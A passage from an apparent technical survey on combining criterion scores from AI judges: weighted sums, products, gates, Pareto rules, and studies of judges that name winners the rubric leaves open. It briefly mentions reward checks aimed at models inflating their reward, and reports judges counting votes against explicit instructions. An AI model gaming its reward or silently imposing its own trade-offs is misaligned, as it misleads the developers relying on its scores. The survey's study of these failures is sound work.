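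Clipping raises every negative total to 0, so answers with totals of −0.1 and −0.9 get the same score. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) keeps negative totals in its evaluation. Its rubrics for 100 tasks contain 3,934 criteria, 415 of which have negative weights. One disastrous answer can therefore lower a system's average more than a worthless answer that scores 0.

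### What a weight means

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. Suppose a developer notices that the judge never gives a safety score below 0.40, and rescales the range from 0.40 to 1 to run from 0 to 1. A's safety score becomes 0 and B's becomes 0.67. The weights are still equal, but B now wins by 0.689 to 0.617. Rescaling affects the ranking in the same way as raising safety's weight from 33% to 45%.

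According to *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026), scores from language models tend to be skewed and squeezed into a narrow range, often around the middle. If a judge gives nearly every answer 0.7 for accuracy but spreads its helpfulness scores widely, helpfulness will largely decide the ranking, even when accuracy has the larger weight.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measure how much each criterion influences the verdict. For each criterion, they take the judge's average score for answers that truly meet it and subtract the average score for answers that don't. They call this gap the criterion's gain, Δ. The criterion's real influence is its weight, w, multiplied by Δ. The judge was Mistral-7B, a small open model, and the score was its log-odds of answering "yes" rather than "no". The gain averaged about 22,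 with a standard deviation of about 9. Under equal weights, a criterion one standard deviation above the average therefore counted about 2.5 times as much as one that was one standard deviation below it.

The obvious remedy is to rescale the scores so that every criterion has the same gain. Fan and colleagues tried this with the true labels in hand, and it made the rankings worse. The share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. To explain this, they split the difference between two answers' totals into three parts:

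Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

B is the lead that the better answer would have if all criteria had the average gain, G is the effect of unequal gains, and E is the effect of the judge's errors. Unequal gains can favour either answer. On the first dataset, the judge ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when G favoured the better answer and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. Rescaling removes G, but it also divides some scores by a very small gain, which magnifies their errors. A small gain often means that the judge can hardly tell whether an answer meets the criterion, so such a criterion should probably have little influence. Fan and colleagues instead cap how far any one criterion can separate two answers, which gave the best rankings among the methods they compared.

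The exact weights often matter less than one might expect. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined the same criterion scores under four weighting schemes. For both judges it tested, accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the simplest scheme. All four schemes were weighted averages, so the experiment did not cover gates or products.

A language model can also combine the scores. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* compared adding up four criterion grades with using a further prompt to turn them into a final label. The prompt method scored highest in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than any other method, but it doesn't show which trade-offs the model made between the criteria.

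### When is it valid to add scores up?

Decision analysis, the study of choices that involve several goals, has a condition for this called preferential independence. The trade-off that someone would accept between some of the criteria must not depend on the levels of the others. With three or more criteria and a few technical assumptions, the condition guarantees that a sum can represent the person's preferences:

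V = v₁(s₁) + v₂(s₂) + … + vₖ(sₖ)

Each v converts a score into its value. Using a weighted sum of raw scores also requires equal steps on a scale to be equally valuable, so raising safety from 0.1 to 0.2 would have to be worth as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

Helpfulness, accuracy and safety can easily break the condition. For an ordinary question, people want the more accurate answer. But if someone asks how to make a nerve agent, instructions with mistakes are better than instructions that work. Whether accuracy is desirable depends on how dangerous the answer is, but a weighted sum rewards accuracy either way. Multiplying the scores doesn't help. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the same condition applies whenever the scores are above zero.

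Rubrics with many small items have a similar problem. A medical rubric might have one item for the right diagnosis and another for explaining the treatment clearly. A clear explanation is of little use if the diagnosis is wrong, but a flat sum still gives it full credit. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises flat sums for treating a rubric as an unordered checklist. It instead builds a graph of how the criteria depend on one another and uses the graph to adjust the scores before adding them.

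### Products, minimums and gates

The product rule multiplies the scores:

R = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

When scores are multiplied, the verdict depends on their ratios. A's helpfulness score is 1.58 times B's and its accuracy score is 1.13 times B's, for a combined advantage of 1.78. B wins because its safety score is twice A's. High scores can still make up for a low one, and A would narrowly win if its safety score were 0.45. Only a score of 0 cannot be offset. OpenAI has used a product of helpfulness and safety scores as a training reward. Products also shrink as criteria are added. An answer that scores 0.9 on each of ten criteria gets only 0.35, so overall scores from rubrics of different lengths are not comparable.

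The minimum rule, R = min(s₁, …, sₖ), does not let a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. It also discards every score except the lowest, so an answer with 0.61 on every criterion beats one with 0.60 on helpfulness and perfect scores elsewhere. When all the scores are yes or no, the minimum and the product are the same rule, and an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies this rule within groups of related criteria, then combines the groups with a weighted average.

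A gate sets a minimum on one or more criteria and uses an ordinary average for the rest:

R = G × (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ)

G is 1 if the answer passes every gate and 0 if it fails any. If the safety gate requires a score of at least 0.5, A scores 0 and B still scores 0.733. Among answers that pass, a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another. For example, if A's safety score were exactly 0.50, A would pass and win by 0.783 to 0.733.

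Gates are common in recent rubrics. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, each criterion has a fixed published weight and some are mandatory. Failing any mandatory criterion gives a score of 0. *CARE* (2026) applies its gate by multiplying the ordinary reward by a series of yes/no scores, each of which checks for a trick that a model might use to inflate its reward.

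Yu and colleagues set the reward to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. Their method stretches the scores within each group of answers before applying these rules, because raw scores often bunch together. For example, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. The stretching must not move scores across the threshold, or the best of several failing answers could get full credit.

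In training, the minimum can apply to a model's average score instead of to each answer. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) maximises one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. A model can meet a threshold for average safety and still give a few very unsafe answers if many others are safe.

### InvisibleBench's automatic failures

*InvisibleBench*, the test of AI systems that support caregivers, combines published weights with automatic failures. Belonging, which covers cultural fit, warmth and practical support, has a weight of 34%. Safety has 20%, memory 16%, and trauma-informed conversation and compliance with an Illinois law on medical advice have 15% each. The weighted sum runs from 0 to 100, but a single automatic failure anywhere in the conversation sets it to 0. A system fails automatically if it misses an explicit crisis signal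 such as "I want to die", gives medical advice or harmful information, or encourages emotional dependence on the AI. A system passes with a score of at least 70 and no automatic failures.

In one worked example, Maria looks after her mother, who has Alzheimer's disease. The model warns her not to double a missed dose, and the judge gives it 95 for handling the crisis. But in its last reply, the model recommends leaving 8 to 12 hours between doses, such as at 8am and 8pm. This counts as dosing advice, so an override sets the conversation's score to 0. Without the override, the published weights would give about 75, which is above the pass mark, even with a compliance score of 0.

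The example also shows the main objection to gates, which is that they ignore severity. The model told Maria to talk to the doctor about the schedule, yet it gets the same 0 as a model that ignores a suicide threat.

The benchmark's published ranking doesn't seem to apply the override. According to the paper, three of the four models gave prohibited medical advice in most scenarios. If those scenarios had been scored as 0, the three models would have averaged below 50%, but their overall scores range from 65.4% to 75.9%. The top model, DeepSeek Chat v3, scored only 27.3% on safety. The weights don't reproduce the overall scores either. The weighted average of GPT-4o Mini's five scores is about 63%, but the table reports 73.0%. Adjusting the weights for scenarios that skip a criterion may explain only part of the gap. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a planned comparison with human experts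 had not yet taken place.

### Where to put the threshold

Most of these thresholds are round numbers that someone chose, but labelled data can also supply them. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, build on a statistical method called conformal risk control. In the simplest case, the developer labels n answers as good or bad and picks a limit α on the share of all answers that are bad and still get through. The method then takes the lowest threshold for which

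(bad answers let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 labelled answers and a limit of 5%, at most four bad ones may get through. The guarantee holds on average, as long as new answers come from the same source as the labelled ones. It would probably fail for a model in training, whose answers keep changing. Pang and colleagues tested the method on factual errors, so its value for safety gates is still unknown.

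### Rules that use only the order

A strict priority order compares two answers on the most important criterion and moves to the next only if they tie. B wins if safety comes first, and A wins if helpfulness or accuracy does. Exact ties are rare on fine-grained scores, so the first criterion decides nearly every comparison. A safety score of 0.81 beats 0.80 even if the safer answer is useless. The rule works better when the first criterion is scored coarsely. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks answers by hard rules first and breaks ties with an average score on softer principles. The hard rules left 41% to 42% of pairs tied. In those pairs, the average favoured the benchmark's preferred answer only 58% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

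A majority vote picks the answer that is ahead on more criteria, which here is A by two to one. It needs no common scale, because only the order on each criterion counts. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) offer some support for trusting order over size in *GOPO*. They argue that reward models are better at judging which answer is better than at judging how much better it is. Their training method, which keeps only the ranking of each group of answers, improved models faster than a standard method that uses the scores.

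A majority vote has two serious weaknesses, however. It ignores the size of each lead, so A's small lead on accuracy counts as much as B's large lead on safety. It also gives overlapping criteria extra votes, so A's leads on helpfulness and accuracy may be almost the same vote counted twice.

Majority voting across criteria can also produce a cycle. If a third answer, C, scores 0.50 for helpfulness, 0.95 for accuracy and 0.60 for safety, then A beats B on helpfulness and accuracy, B beats C on helpfulness and safety, and C beats A on accuracy and safety, so the vote gives no best answer among the three.

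Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that an equal-weight average becomes a majority vote when each criterion records only a win, a tie or a loss. They also found judges voting this way when the prompt forbade it. They gave six open models five yes/no criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and use of a required word. The models were told to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted. Some chose winners anyway, and in all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both presentation orders, that answer was ahead on more criteria.

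Pareto dominance is the most cautious rule. One answer wins only if it is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. If each answer leads on some criterion, neither wins. The rule needs no weights or common scale, but it leaves some pairs undecided. Pan and colleagues applied it to HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared answers on four criteria and could also name an overall winner. The rule decided 78% of 30,425 comparisons. Among those where the person named a winner, the rule's choice differed from theirs only 0.9% of the time. A strong halo effect in a judge also raises the share of decided pairs, so a high share is not always a good sign.

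A compromise between Pareto dominance and a fixed weighted sum is for the developer to set a range of acceptable weights and pick an answer only if it wins under all of them. Suppose the developer in our example is sure only that safety deserves at least half the weight. The weighting that most favours A is then half on safety and half on helpfulness, and B still wins by 0.700 to 0.675. B therefore wins under every permitted weighting, so nobody has to agree on the exact weights.

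On HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues let each of the four weights vary between 0.20 and 0.40. This settled another 756 comparisons and raised the decided share to 80.5%. The new verdicts disagreed with people's overall choices 3.9% of the time, a higher rate than for the Pareto verdicts. A second range allowed the criterion covering trust, ethics and safety a weight of up to 0.55. The rule then withheld a verdict in all 238 cases where only that criterion favoured the other answer.

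### What happens to the judge's mistakes

So far the scores have been exact. Now suppose the judge gives A a safety score of 0.50 when the right score is 0.40.

| Rule | A with the right score | A with the error | B | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.750 | 0.783 | 0.733 | A still wins |
| Product | 0.342 | 0.428 | 0.384 | Changes from B to A |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | B still wins |
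| Safety gate at 0.5 | 0 | 0.783 | 0.733 | Changes from B to A |

The average passes on a third of the error, while the gate turns it into a jump of 0.783. Averaging also lets independent errors partly cancel. If each score has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two scores correlate at ρ, the error of the average has a standard deviation of

σ × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

With three criteria and σ at 0.10, the standard deviation of the error in the mean score is 0.058 when the errors are independent. It rises to 0.071 when they correlate at 0.26, the average residual halo Sunkavalli found, and to 0.10 when all the errors are shared.

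A verdict's reliability also depends on how close the scores are to the point where the verdict would change, so a smaller error in the total doesn't always make it more reliable. A leads on the plain average by only 0.017, so independent errors of this size in all six scores would make B win about 42% of the time. The same errors would get A past the safety gate only 16% of the time, because its true safety score is one standard deviation of the error below the threshold. If that score were 0.49, just below the threshold, A would pass 46% of the time.

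The minimum rule is also biased, because it tends to pick whichever score the judge has set too low. If three criteria each have a true score of 0.80 and independent errors of 0.10, the lowest of the three scores averages about 0.72, and this average falls further as criteria are added.

Gates similarly become harsher as their number grows. If the judge wrongly fails a good answer on 3% of mandatory items, and its errors are independent, an answer with ten such items has a 26% chance of a false 0. The same risk arises in InvisibleBench's long conversations, where a violation in any turn is enough to fail. A false alarm rate of 1% per turn would fail 18% of faultless 20-turn conversations. The benchmark reduces the risk by taking the majority verdict of its five crisis-check runs. If each run were wrong 10% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than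 1% of the time. But repeated runs of one judge share many mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller.

A lenient judge that adds 0.10 to every score leaves the ranking by average unchanged. But with a safety gate at 0.5, it would pass every answer with a true safety score of 0.40 or more, including A.

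## What does a judge do when criteria conflict and no rule is given?

Many judge prompts contain no rule for combining the criteria. The MT-Bench prompt, for example, lists helpfulness, accuracy and four other qualities, but gives no rule for choosing between a more helpful answer and a more accurate one. Judges usually name a winner anyway. Their choice depends on a trade-off that the developer never specified, though it may match what most people would pick.

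### When the criteria leave the winner open

In the previous section's example, answer A leads by 0.35 on helpfulness and 0.10 on accuracy, while answer B leads by 0.40 on safety. To work out whether a rubric settles such a case, Pan and colleagues start from the set of admissible weights, W, which contains every weighting that the rubric allows. Each weighting gives a difference between the two total scores:

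w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

Each d is A's score minus B's score on one criterion. The lowest and highest values of the weighted sum of these differences across W, the set of permitted weightings, form an interval. If the whole interval lies above zero, A wins under every permitted weighting, and if it lies below zero, B does. If it includes values on both sides of zero, the winner depends on the weighting, so the rubric doesn't determine one.

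If a rubric doesn't specify weights, it allows any that are at least zero and add up to 1. The interval then runs from −0.40, with all the weight on safety, to +0.35, with all of it on helpfulness. Giving every criterion a weight of at least 0.2 narrows the interval to between −0.15 and +0.15, so either A or B could still win. With at least half the weight on safety, as in the previous section, the interval runs from −0.40 to −0.025, so B always wins. The scores in the example are already exact, so more precise scoring can't replace the choice of weights.

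An interval can also end exactly at zero, which means that one answer never loses but sometimes ties. Pan and colleagues give no verdict in this case either. Narrowing the set of weightings may remove the tie, unless the two answers tie under every weighting in W.

Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge names a winner that the rubric doesn't determine and doesn't state the trade-off behind the choice. The term describes only the judge's output, not its internal reasoning. An agreement rate can't detect the problem, because an unsupported verdict may still match the reference label.

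The people who write those labels also have to weigh conflicting criteria without a rule. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that a principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't settle borderline cases in advance, and that the priorities annotators apply in practice differ between datasets. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examined two sets of human preference labels used in training and found that annotators had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily. A judge that matches such labels reproduces the annotators' unstated trade-offs, which may not be the ones the developer wants.

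### Picking a winner when told not to

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges can recognise an undetermined case. It pairs generated answers to simple questions, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger. Each answer passes or fails on five criteria, including correctness and use of a required word. A program checks every answer, so the criterion scores are certain. In 2,566 of the 4,200 pairs, one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Another 289 pairs are equal on every criterion, and the remaining 1,345 contain a conflict.

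In the main test, the judge receives five entries, each stating whether a criterion favours A, B or neither, but doesn't see the questions or answers. It also receives the Pareto rule, with the labels "equal" for entries that are all neutral and "underdetermined" for a conflict. The prompt forbids the judge to add weights, priorities or a majority vote, so it only needs to apply the rule.

Six open models, all running without a reasoning step, correctly answered all 2,855 pairs that had no conflict between criteria. On pairs with a conflict, they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases.

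| Judge | Conflicts on which it picked a winner | Conflicts on which it picked the same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 5% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22% | 12% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 18% | 5% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10% | 8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 9% | 0% |

Many of the models' choices depended on presentation order. The six models picked a winner 2,233 times in the original order, but they picked the same answer again in only 577 of those cases (26%) when the labels were swapped. On 57% of the conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose the answer labeled A in both orders.

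The 577 stable choices are the forbidden majority votes described in the previous section. When equal numbers of criteria favoured each answer, no model picked the same answer in both orders. However, the entries did not name the criteria, so a judge could not put correctness ahead of concision, and counting was the most obvious shortcut. This is good evidence that these models count votes despite an instruction not to, but it is no basis for predicting how they would weigh safety against helpfulness.

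The models were even less cautious when an ordinary prompt gave them the full text and asked which answer was better overall. On a subset of 849 conflicts, they picked a winner 97% to 100% of the time, although the prompt allowed a tie. Picking a winner did not violate the prompt's instructions.

### What reasoning improves

Turning on reasoning almost eliminates failures to follow the rule. Pan and colleagues gave three open models all 243 combinations of the five entries, in three formats and both orders, with three repetitions. The models picked a winner in 21% of the 9,720 judgments on conflicts with reasoning off, but in only two with reasoning on. With reasoning on, they also got all 3,402 judgments without a conflict right, so they weren't just withholding every verdict. In one of the two failures, the model noted a four-to-one conflict and then named the answer that four criteria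 favoured.

Without reasoning, the format mattered a great deal. Qwen3-8B picked winners on 79% of conflicts when the entries were short labels, but on only 8% when the same information appeared as a table. A developer who can't use a reasoning model could try a clearer layout, or do the last step in a few lines of ordinary code.

The task is harder when the judge must read the answers and score the criteria itself. Each model judged 200 conflicts, each shown in both orders, with the rule in the prompt. Qwen3-8B picked a winner in 84 of its 400 judgments, the larger Qwen3.8-27B in 31, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol in none.

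Pan and colleagues then removed the rule and let GPT-6.1-sol explain its choice or withhold a verdict. It picked a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments (44%), even though its own criterion scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of those 176 judgments (29.8% of the 400), it gave no reason for letting one answer's advantages outweigh the other's.

| Criteria favouring each answer | Judgments | Share with a winner |
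|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 96% |

In all 166 cases where the judge picked a winner and the counts were unequal, it picked the response favored by more criteria. The judge knew what the criteria were this time, so this is better evidence of vote counting than the test with unnamed entries. Majority voting is a legitimate rule if the developer has chosen it, but it counts using a required word as much as answering correctly, which few developers would want.

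The 29.8% probably overstates how hard it is to get a judge to disclose its reasons. The prompt allowed an explanation without requiring one, and 52 of the 119 replies contained only scores and a verdict. The same model explained its trade-offs more often, but also made them much more often, when it scored 73 pairs of real chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. It reported a conflict in 37 judgments and named a winner in 36 of them, giving a reason for the trade-off in 29.

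A judge's stated reason may not be its real one, especially since Feuer and colleagues found judges whose overall verdicts had little to do with their own criterion scores. Another way to discover a judge's trade-offs is to observe what it chooses in cases designed to make priorities conflict. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) did this in medicine by asking five commercial models to compare pairs of synthetic blood-glucose profiles for type 1 diabetes.

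### Scoring on behalf of other people

A judge can follow the right rule and still reach a verdict the people it represents would reject, because it scores the criteria differently than they do. Pan and colleagues studied this with MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. Four people judged each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference.

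In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the raters disagreed on about 39% of the pairs, not counting those where everyone had at most a slight preference. They also found a weighted kappa of only 0.268 between raters. They examined samples of the divided pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to taste or ambiguous requests. The most common source was the length of the answers, which played a part in 38% of cases. Mistakes in the answers played a part in 14%.

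Raters disagree partly because they have no rule for weighing the criteria against each other. On 23 of the pairs that Pan and colleagues examined, the criteria conflicted and all four raters agreed on which answer each one favoured. Raters still chose opposite overall winners on seven of those pairs. In four of the seven, the opposing raters had given identical strengths of preference on every criterion. Raters never split this way on the 50 pairs where they agreed the criteria didn't conflict. The sample is small, but it shows that people can agree on every score and still reasonably disagree on the verdict.

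AI judges had a different difficulty with the same 23 pairs, because their scores often showed no conflict where four people had agreed that there was one. Pan and colleagues told the models to withhold a verdict on any conflict, but GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Neither model broke the rule, since each time its own scores put one answer ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. A halo effect could cause this, and so could ordinary differences of opinion about the criteria.

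Pan and colleagues next removed the AI judge to separate the effect of the scores from that of the rule. They applied Pareto dominance to the criterion scores of 80 MultiPref raters with enough data, then repeated this with each rater's scores replaced by the average of the other three raters' scores. Both times, they compared the result with the original rater's overall preference. On the 2,707 comparisons where both versions gave a winner and the rater had a clear preference, the winner differed from the rater's preference in 0.6% of cases (16) using the rater's own scores and 28.8% (780) using the other raters' average.

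The increase must come from the substituted scores, because the rule, the comparisons and the overall preferences were all the same. Suppose one rater prefers A because she finds it more helpful and sees no other difference. If the other three find B more helpful on average, the rule correctly returns B from their scores, but that is the wrong verdict for her. Averaging isn't the cause, because in a further test on 2,175 comparisons, using a single other rater's scores still produced 29.9% disagreement, against 0.6% with the rater's own.

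The 0.6% probably makes a rater's own scores look better than they are, because the same person gave the criterion scores and the overall preference, and a general liking for one answer may have influenced them all. Much of the 28.8% may be the usual disagreement between people about which answer is better, so it doesn't show that scoring by criterion loses more information than asking the other raters for an overall verdict would.

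An AI judge always scores on behalf of someone else, so the higher figure is the more relevant one. To check this, Pan and colleagues had two models score the criteria for new MultiPref pairs, then applied the Pareto rule to the scores. The verdicts disagreed with a rater's clear preference in 56 of 153 cases (37%) for GPT-6.1-sol and 94 of 253 (37%) for Qwen3.8-27B. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 28.8% because the researchers had chosen a particular mix of pairs. When the models gave the verdict themselves, the rate was 36% for both. If a judge's scores differ from those the person it scores for would have given, a better rule for combining them can't fix that.

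The first step is therefore to decide whose judgment the judge should represent. That choice also affects validation. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that ambiguous criteria can make several ratings correct, and that how researchers collect and combine human ratings can change which judge they select. A judge may not apply another person's standard just because the prompt describes it. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 safety judges and found that they could learn from new information but seldom changed their evaluations when the prompt defined safety differently from their own prior view.

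A judge's verdicts also give little indication of whether people are divided. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge using the Arena-Hard prompt named a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref pairs with divided raters and 73.1% of those with strong agreement. When raters were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. The prompt had no policy for such cases, so the judge in effect applied its own.

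### Declaring part of the trade-off

Pan and colleagues found on HUMAINE that declaring a range of weights settles more comparisons. For that dataset, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK. Participants chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models, and compared the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of the interaction, and trust, ethics and safety.

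Pan and colleagues first let each criterion's weight vary from 0.20 to 0.40. If three criteria favour A and one favours B, the worst weighting for A gives B's criterion 0.40 and the other three a total of 0.60, so A still leads by 0.20 and wins. If two criteria favour A, one favours B and one is neutral, the worst weighting gives each side 0.40, so there is no verdict. By choosing this range, the developer has in effect decided that it takes three criteria to outvote one.

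This declaration produced the 756 extra verdicts described in the previous section. The second range, designed to protect safety, raised the cap on safety's weight to 0.55, kept the cap of 0.40 on the other three criteria and lowered the minimum to 0.10. If safety favours B and the other three criteria favour A, A can lose by 0.55 to 0.45, so the rule gives no verdict. If only communication style favours B, A still wins by at least 0.20.

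The safety-protective range kept 518 of the 756 extra verdicts and withheld the 238 in which the other criteria had outvoted safety. This reduced the share of comparisons with a verdict from 80.5% to 79.7% and removed 14 of the 28 disagreements with people's overall choices. Where the person had named a winner, the withheld verdicts disagreed with that choice 6.2% of the time (14 of 225), compared with 2.8% for the kept verdicts (14 of 498). Outvoting safety therefore seems riskier than outvoting another criterion, though each rate is based on only 14 disagreements.

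In the other 211 of those 225 cases, people preferred the answer that was worse on safety, so most of the withheld verdicts matched what participants wanted. A developer may still have good reason to protect safety, but agreement with these participants isn't a strong one. HUMAINE is also a poor test of how people treat serious risks. Petrova and colleagues report ties in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% for the overall winner. They suggest that the models may have been similarly safe, or that open conversations seldom gave people a chance to see a difference.

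The withheld comparisons are a sensible place to focus human review. An equal-weight average produced a winner in 26,710 HUMAINE comparisons. The first weight range would have withheld 2,222 of those verdicts (8%), including 54% of the cases in which the person chose the opposite winner.

People who find it hard to state weights can show the trade-off they want through examples. Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier conflicts per MultiPref rater to infer which weights fitted that rater's choices. For two of the 80 raters, no weights did. The method added 110 verdicts across 4,847 comparisons. The rater had a clear preference in 106 of those 110 cases, and the verdict was wrong in 16 of the 106 (15%). A few examples were evidently a weak guide to how a rater would settle the next conflict.

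### Putting accuracy first

The most direct remedy is to state in the prompt which criteria take priority. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured how much this changes GPT-4.1's verdicts on Arena-Hard v2.0. For each of 500 coding and maths prompts, the judge compared fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. It saw each pair in both orders, and the average of its two verdicts determined a win, a tie or a loss.

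The benchmark's default prompt has the judge write its own answer first, then consider qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and concision. Yorke's alternative makes correctness the primary criterion and treats helpfulness and safety as constraints. Under this alternative, a more helpful but less correct answer should get the lower rating. However, it sets no minimum for safety and includes no rule for cases where the more accurate answer is less safe.

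Switching to the accuracy-first prompt changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts, but most of this was instability that would have appeared anyway. Even at temperature 0, 21.2% of outcomes changed when Yorke reran the default prompt, and 19.3% changed when he reran the accuracy-first prompt. Subtracting the average of these two rates leaves an excess of 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.1).

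The aggregate score fell by only 0.49 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (the confidence interval for the change was −1.90 to +0.95), because changes in favour of each model largely cancelled out. This would barely affect a comparison of the two models, but anyone using the verdicts as training labels would have got a different label on more than a quarter of the prompts.

Many of the changes were moves into or out of a tie. The winner reversed on 5.1% of prompts, 3.3 percentage points more than reruns alone produced. Close cases were the least stable. Rerunning the default prompt changed 43% of outcomes where a separate run had produced an exact tie, but only about 5% where that run had produced the largest leads.

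We can't attribute the 6.7 points to the priority on accuracy alone, because the new prompt also dropped the instruction to write an answer first. Because the study measures change rather than correctness, it doesn't establish which prompt gave better verdicts. Yorke had no human or ground-truth labels, apart from four prompts whose answers could be checked directly. On one of these, a programming problem, GPT-4.1 mini's code failed all three worked examples and o3-mini's passed them all. In an earlier run, the judge gave a decisive win to the failing code under the default prompt but preferred the working code under the accuracy-first prompt. When Yorke repeated the default prompt three months later, however, the judge also chose the working code.

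## Can the weights be learned from human preferences?

Writing a priority into the prompt leaves the judge to decide how large each trade-off should be. A developer can instead estimate the weights from choices that people have already made. The simplest method puts a weighted sum inside the Bradley–Terry model:

P(people prefer A) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ)

As before, each d is A's score minus B's on one criterion, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most likely. If people often choose the more accurate answer even when it is less helpful, the fit gives accuracy a larger weight.

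Weights can be learned from human preferences only if the data contain trade-offs between criteria. When one answer scores higher on every criterion, any positive weights predict the same winner. Weights are also hard to learn when criteria overlap. Helpfulness and correctness are so strongly correlated in HelpSteer2 that its ratings reveal little about how to divide the weight between the two.

### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

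A single set of weights is also too rigid for a judge used on every kind of question. Safety matters a great deal for a question about mixing cleaning products but hardly at all for one about an integral. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model that sets its weights separately for each prompt.

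Many preference datasets begin as ratings, which their builders reduce to a winner and a loser, so a 5 against a 1 looks the same as a 3 against a 2. For ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues started from the original ratings instead. They pooled eight datasets with 19 rated objectives in total, including helpfulness, correctness, truthfulness, code readability and a yes/no label for safety, and rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They kept nearly identical objectives such as correctness and truthfulness separate because different raters had scored them, people in one dataset and GPT-4 in another.

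The base was an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model with a single output. As in the HelpSteer2 reward model, a new layer turns the internal state at the end of an answer into predicted ratings, in this case 19 of them. Training minimises

Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)²

over whichever objectives have a rating for that answer. Only the new layer changes, so this step is ordinary linear regression and ran on a CPU.

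Most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity, so any positive weights would have favoured long answers. ArmoRM therefore adjusts each rating:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r(verbosity)

The researchers chose each λ so that the adjusted rating had no correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback, a large set of rated answers. Suppose λ for helpfulness is 0.3. An answer scoring 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.90 for verbosity drops to 0.53, while one scoring 0.75 and 0.40 drops to 0.63 and now ranks higher. Because λ is the same for every prompt, the correction also penalises long answers to questions that need them.

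The weights come from a gate, a small neural network that reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins. It produces 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The final score is

R = g₁(x)r₁′ + g₂(x)r₂′ + … + g₁₉(x)r₁₉′

where x is the prompt and each g is a weight. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, minimising

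−log σ(β(R of the chosen answer − R of the rejected answer))

where β is a scale factor that the training also learns. The rest of the model stayed frozen, so the preference pairs could change the weights but not the ratings.

A gate can change which answer wins. In the earlier example, answer A scores 0.95 for helpfulness, 0.90 for accuracy and 0.40 for safety, while answer B scores 0.60, 0.80 and 0.80. If the gate sets the weights to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 for a harmless prompt, A wins by 0.90 to 0.71. If it sets them to 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60 for a risky prompt, B wins by 0.76 to 0.61.

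For any one prompt, though, this is still a weighted sum, so high scores can make up for low ones. The gate also can't make a weight negative, so for the earlier request about a nerve agent, it can shrink the weight on accuracy almost to zero but can't make accuracy lower an answer's score.

### How much did the gate help?

ArmoRM did very well on the first RewardBench in 2024. The overall score below also includes some older test sets at half weight.

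| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 reward model, 340B | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
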